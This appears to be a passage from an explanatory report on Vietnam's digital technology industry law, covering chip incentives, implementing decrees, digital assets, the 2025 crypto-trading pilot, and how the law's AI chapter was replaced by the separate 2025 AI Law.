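The engineer's benefits are the closest to automatic, but they still depend partly on the plant's location. The tax exemption covers projects for the "production" of chips, but Article 28 lists production and packaging separately, so a tax officer could argue that packaging outside a zone doesn't qualify. The engineer could reasonably reply that Decree 353 includes packaging in the manufacture of hardware. Inside a zone, this dispute wouldn't arise because the exemption there covers digital technology work generally.

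### What had happened by December 2026

The Government approved an implementation plan in September 2025. VGP reported that the plan gave the Ministry of Science and Technology until the end of that month to submit two decrees, one on the law in general and one on the zones, and until the end of the year to submit a development programme. The ministry also had to write five circulars in time for 1 January 2026 and draft a semiconductor strategy.

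The Government of Vietnam issued Decree 353 and *Decree 354/2025/ND-CP on concentrated digital technology zones* on 31 December 2025, one day before most of the law took effect. Decree 354 allows every stage of chip work in the zones, from research to packaging and testing, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Criteria and conditions for establishing concentrated digital technology zones*.

Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the development programme as Decision 840 on 13 May 2026, according to VOV's *Vietnam sets US$300 billion digital technology revenue goal for 2030*. Hung had already left office. The decision, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Phê duyệt Chương trình phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số*, dates the ministry's proposal to 25 April 2016, presumably a mistake for 2026. The 2026 date would make the proposal nearly four months late.

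The programme runs from 2026 to 2030. By the end, the industry should have revenue of at least US$300 billion, 100,000 companies, more than 3 million workers and 16 to 20 concentrated zones. Every province should have licensed at least one controlled test. Vietnamese companies should be exporting at least US$55 billion a year, after average annual growth of at least 30%.

The export target is the most useful of these for judging Hung's aims because it excludes foreign-owned factories. It is also demanding, since growth of 30% a year for five years would multiply exports by about 3.7. The target for zones may be too easy, as Ho Chi Minh City alone wanted 17 new ones, according to a headline linked from Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu’à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026).

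The programme offers chip designers help with design software, shared libraries of ready-made circuit designs and "tape-out" (sending a finished design to a factory for a trial run). A national centre would provide much of this. The main text sets no overall budget and relies on the same mixture of state funds, loans and private money as Article 11. The programme also requires provinces to study and issue their own support policies. This requirement came almost a year after Article 28 took effect, which suggests the cash grants were still at an early stage in much of the country.

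Decree 401/2026, which the Government announced in November, caps fines under the law at VND 100 million for individuals and VND 200 million for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The fine for breaking the rules on supplying data to the industry's official database is VND 10 million to 60 million. The decree takes effect on 22 December 2026, according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026), so the law went nearly a year without its own schedule of fines.

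Companies that falsify documents to get incentives for key products face fines of up to VND 200 million (about US$7,700), according to Báo Đầu Tư's *Phạt tới 200 triệu đồng nếu gian dối để hưởng chính sách* (2026). The maximum fine is less than 0.05% of the tax that the packaging plant in the example would save. A fine this small won't deter much fraud by itself, so deterrence will depend on whether officials also recover the money and, in serious cases, prosecute.

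## What does the law say about digital assets and AI, and does it still apply?

The chapter on digital assets still applies, but the chapter on AI lasted only two months before a separate law replaced it. In both chapters the Assembly followed Hung's approach of stating principles and leaving the rules to the Government.

### What counts as a digital asset

Article 46 defines digital assets as assets under Vietnam's Civil Code that take the form of digital data and that people create, issue, store, transfer and authenticate with digital technology. Article 47 names two main kinds. Virtual assets are those that people can use for exchange or investment. Crypto assets are those that rely on cryptography, or a technology with a similar function, for authentication. An asset can be both, because the first definition depends on its use and the second on its technology. The Government can later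 specify what belongs in a third category, "other digital assets".

The definitions of virtual and crypto assets both exclude securities, digital forms of state money and other financial assets. Bitcoin fits both definitions because people invest in it, it runs on cryptography and no state issues it. A dollar stablecoin, a token that a company promises to redeem for one US dollar, is harder to classify because officials could see it either as a digital form of state money or as a private promise.

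A tokenised share is a company share recorded on a blockchain. It's still a security, so it isn't a virtual or crypto asset, even though it uses cryptography. It might count as an "other digital asset", because the general definition in Article 46 has no exclusions, but securities law would govern it either way.

A sword in an online game could count as a digital asset or not, depending on what players can do with it. If they can sell it to each other, it looks like a virtual asset, and if it is also a blockchain token, it's a crypto asset too. But many publishers only license items to players and forbid them to sell, and Vietnam's rules on online games bar players from converting items back into money. A player with an item like that may not own an asset.

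The bill that Hung presented in October 2024 instead described digital assets as intangible assets protected by intellectual property and civil law. Intellectual property law is a poor fit for most of these assets. Copyright lets the author of a song stop other people copying it, but a bitcoin has no author in that sense, and its value depends on a shared ledger that stops anyone spending the same coin twice. The reference to intellectual property could also have misled buyers, since someone who buys a token linked to a picture doesn't usually get the copyright in the picture. The final definition relies on the Civil Code alone, and copyright law still covers songs and pictures separately.

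### What recognition as property changes

The Civil Code gives owners the right to possess, use and dispose of their property. If a thief takes someone's bitcoin, the owner can ask a court to order its return. A buyer can sue a seller who takes the money and never delivers the tokens, and heirs can claim a dead relative's tokens as part of the estate. Courts can also divide tokens in a divorce or use them to pay creditors.

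The legal status of digital assets used to be less certain. In 2017 a court in Ben Tre province cancelled a tax bill of about VND 2.6 billion against a bitcoin trader because Vietnamese law didn't recognise virtual currency as a good or a service. The trader benefited from that lack of recognition, so recognition can also disadvantage owners. The income tax law of December 2025 now covers transfers of digital assets.

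Article 46 doesn't specify which of the Civil Code's four kinds of property (things, money, valuable papers and property rights) a bitcoin is. A sceptical judge could read "assets under the Civil Code" as a test that each token must pass to count as property. The more natural reading is that the Assembly meant to recognise digital assets as property, because the chapter would otherwise achieve very little and "property rights" is broad enough to include most tokens.

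Recognition also has practical limits. Nobody can move a bitcoin without its private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, so heirs who can't find the key own something they can't use. Many people leave their coins with an exchange. If the exchange goes bankrupt, its customers might own particular coins, or they might only have a claim for money alongside its other creditors. Article 48 leaves the Government to set the rules on establishing ownership, issuing tokens, preventing money laundering and running a crypto business.

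The chapter doesn't license any exchange or make crypto assets a means of payment. The phrase "exchange or investment" only describes what people can do with virtual assets, and the State Bank of Vietnam has long held that bitcoin is not a lawful way to pay. A café in Hanoi that takes bitcoin for coffee would still be breaking the payment rules, even though the customer owns the bitcoin.

### The crypto-asset pilot

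On 9 September 2025, almost four months before Articles 46 to 48 came into force, Deputy Prime Minister Ho Duc Phoc signed a resolution starting a five-year pilot of crypto-asset trading, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam launches five-year crypto trading market pilot programme*. The Ministry of Finance licenses the exchanges. The Investor's *Vietnam officially pilots crypto asset market* reports that the market will continue under the same resolution if the five years end without a new law.

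Under the five-year trial, only Vietnamese companies can run a crypto exchange, all trading must be in dong, and an exchange needs capital of at least VND 10 trillion (US$379 million), as Bloomberg Law's *Vietnam Tests Crypto Trading Market With Five-Year Trial* (2025) reported. That is more than three times the minimum capital for a Vietnamese commercial bank. An exchange's computer systems must also meet level 4 of Vietnam's five information security levels before it opens.

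Under the pilot, Vietnamese companies can issue new crypto assets only to foreign investors, who can trade them only with each other. Foreigners can open accounts at a licensed exchange, and so can Vietnamese people who already hold crypto assets, according to *Vietnam*, a note on the resolution by the law firm Baker McKenzie. This seems to exclude Vietnamese people who have never owned crypto assets.

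The split between foreign and domestic investors is in tension with the official aims. By August 2026 the Government hoped crypto assets would become a new source of capital for the economy, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam moves to launch digital asset market as new capital channel* (2026). The same month, *Những tài sản nào được niêm yết trên sàn tiền số* (Khương Nha, 2026) reported that the exchanges would first list five types of asset, including commodities, cash flows, real estate and green products. Those descriptions suggest tokens backed by something tangible, rather than bitcoin. If Vietnamese companies issue the tokens under the pilot, domestic investors can't buy them, and the new capital will have to come from abroad.

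Licensing has been slow. The Ministry of Finance began accepting applications on 20 January 2026, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Begins Accepting License Applications for Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* (2026). Deputy Finance Minister Nguyen Duc Chi later told a forum in Hanoi that the authorities had approved five companies to prepare for the pilot and that trading could begin as early as the third quarter, TechNode Global reported. Trading did not begin that quarter. In October one applicant, CAEX, announced that it had passed its level 4 security assessment and was ready for a licence, according to Khương Nha (2026), in *Khi nào Việt Nam có sàn giao dịch tài sản mã hóa*.

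The ministry was still adding rules in November, when it issued a circular on reporting and disclosure that covers issuing, trading and safekeeping (Tấn Minh, 2026, *Hướng dẫn chế độ báo cáo, công bố thông tin*). Two weeks later, companies were still working on their capital, technology and security (Tấn Minh, 2026, *Thị trường tài sản mã hóa*). On 27 November the pilot market had still not opened, though three companies had met important conditions on capital and technology (Bạch Dương, 2026, *Thị trường thí điểm tài sản mã hóa có kịp khởi động*). A weak crypto market might also make the applicants more cautious about starting.

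The delay also affects traders. Under the resolution, penalties for Vietnamese investors who trade outside licensed exchanges begin six months after the ministry licenses the first exchange. A July 2026 decree set the fine at up to VND 50 million (US$1,900), according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam fines crypto traders up to $1,900 for using unlicensed platforms* (2026). If the decree keeps to the resolution's timetable and the first licence is issued in December 2026, fines would not begin before June 2027. Until then, Vietnamese traders could keep using the foreign platforms that the pilot is supposed to replace.

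### What the AI chapter required

Chapter IV of the law, Articles 41 to 45, opened with principles for AI. AI had to serve human prosperity and happiness, be transparent and explainable, and respect rights and data protection law. The people responsible also had to keep AI within human control and ensure they could control its algorithms and models. The chapter set no test for whether a system was under control. Ministers could issue guidance on the principles for their own sectors.

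Article 43 covered two groups of systems. A high-risk system was one that, in certain uses, could cause serious harm to people's health, rights or legitimate interests, or to the public interest, social order or safety. The article made three exceptions:

- systems that perform one or a few specific tasks with limited impact;
- systems that help people optimise the results of their work;
- systems that check finished human work for errors without replacing human decisions.

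The second exception was potentially very wide. A company selling hospitals software that reads scans and suggests a diagnosis could argue that it only helps doctors do their work better, even though a mistake could kill a patient. The Vietnamese version lacked two limits found in the European Union's AI Act, which restricts a similar exception to improving work that a person has already completed and withholds all its exceptions from systems that profile people.

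The other group was systems "with significant impacts", which meant multi-purpose systems with many users, many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a lot of data. This presumably meant large chatbots. The article gave no figures, and it required the Government to write detailed rules only on how to manage such systems, not on where to set the threshold. The rules would have covered technical standards, transparency, data, supervision and security, and could have differed between sectors.

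Article 44 required that people be told when they were dealing directly with an AI system, unless this was already clear to them. It also required AI-generated products listed by the Minister of Science and Technology to carry a mark that users or machines could recognise.

A company's duties depended on its role. Developers, who research and build systems, had to follow the principles. Providers, who sell systems under their own brand, also had to handle notices and marks and meet the rules for high-risk and significant systems. Deployers, who manage systems in use, had to meet those rules and follow every principle except the one on controlling algorithms and models. That exception makes sense because a hospital that can decide when to switch off its scan reader usually can't change the model inside it.

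### Did AI need its own law?

Keeping AI in Hung's bill was a sensible way to get some rules quickly, since a separate law would have had to start with a new policy dossier. The Assembly's reviewing committee had preferred this approach in October 2024. But it left AI with only five articles in a law mainly about industry.

The Assembly changed course within six months. It passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025, while Hung was still minister and before the AI chapter had taken effect. In Lao Động's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology*, Tran Van Son, deputy director of a digital technology institute in Hung's ministry, called the separate law inevitable. The newspaper presented the law as a response to weak control over personal data risks and algorithmic errors, unclear liability when AI causes harm, and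 the lack of a stable legal basis for companies to invest. These are the ministry's reasons as Son and the newspaper gave them, and Hung may have had others.

The point about liability is strong because the AI chapter had no rule on who pays for harm. Under Article 29 of the new law, the deployer of a high-risk system must compensate people the system harms, even if the deployer followed all the rules. The deployer can then recover the money from the developer or provider if they have agreed to that. The point about stability is less convincing, since companies had to read two sets of AI rules in six months.

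The new law is also much closer to the European model. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* found that it takes many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act. The main differences from the old chapter are clear in the translation that the Government's news portal published as VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

| Subject | AI chapter of the 2025 industry law | AI Law |
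|---|---|---|
| Groups of systems | High-risk, and significant impacts | High, medium and low risk |
| Who classifies a system | Not specified | The provider, which must notify the ministry if the risk is medium or high |
| Exceptions to high risk | Three | None in the statute |
| Marks on AI output | Products on the minister's list | AI-generated audio, images and video |
| Check before a high-risk system enters use | Left to Government rules | Mandatory assessment |

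Under the new law, the seller of the scan reader can no longer rely on the exception for systems that help people work. The seller has to classify the software and, if the risk is high, show that it meets the requirements before a hospital uses it. Article 21 of the AI Law also makes limited provision for controlled testing. It refers companies to the science and innovation law for the general terms of a trial, but lets officials use the results to reduce or waive a company's duties.

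Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) calls Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force. This claim is more modest than the ministry's claim about the industry law, and much easier to check.

### What the AI Law repealed

Article 33 of the AI Law repealed all of Chapter IV of the industry law. It also removed four provisions elsewhere: the definition of an AI system in Article 3, the policy of promoting AI in Article 4, the ban on harmful uses of AI in Article 12, and an item in Article 34 that put high-risk systems and marked AI products in the industry's official database.

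VGP's English translation gets the last of these wrong. It refers to "point d" of Article 34, which covers concentrated digital technology zones, but the Vietnamese text published by LuatVietnam (2025) has "điểm đ" (point đ). In Vietnamese lists, đ is a separate letter that comes after d. Readers of the English version would wrongly conclude that the database had lost its information on zones and kept its information on AI.

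The repeal took effect with the rest of the AI Law on 1 March 2026. The AI chapter had come into force on 1 January, so it applied for 59 days. The Government had little reason to write detailed rules for a chapter that would apply so briefly, and without them the duties on high-risk systems would have been hard to enforce.

Article 35 of the AI Law gives older systems more time to comply. Those already in use before 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. In December 2026, a hospital that had installed its AI scan reader in 2025 was therefore not bound by the old chapter and not yet subject to most of the new duties. Officials can still order the hospital to stop using the system if they find that it could cause serious harm.

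Some of the industry law's AI provisions still apply. Article 1 still lists AI among the law's subjects, and the incentives for AI systems and data centres remain. Article 20 of the AI Law refers AI companies to the industry law, among others, for the highest available incentives. But the industry law no longer defines an AI system, so an official deciding whether a company qualifies presumably has to use the AI Law's definition.
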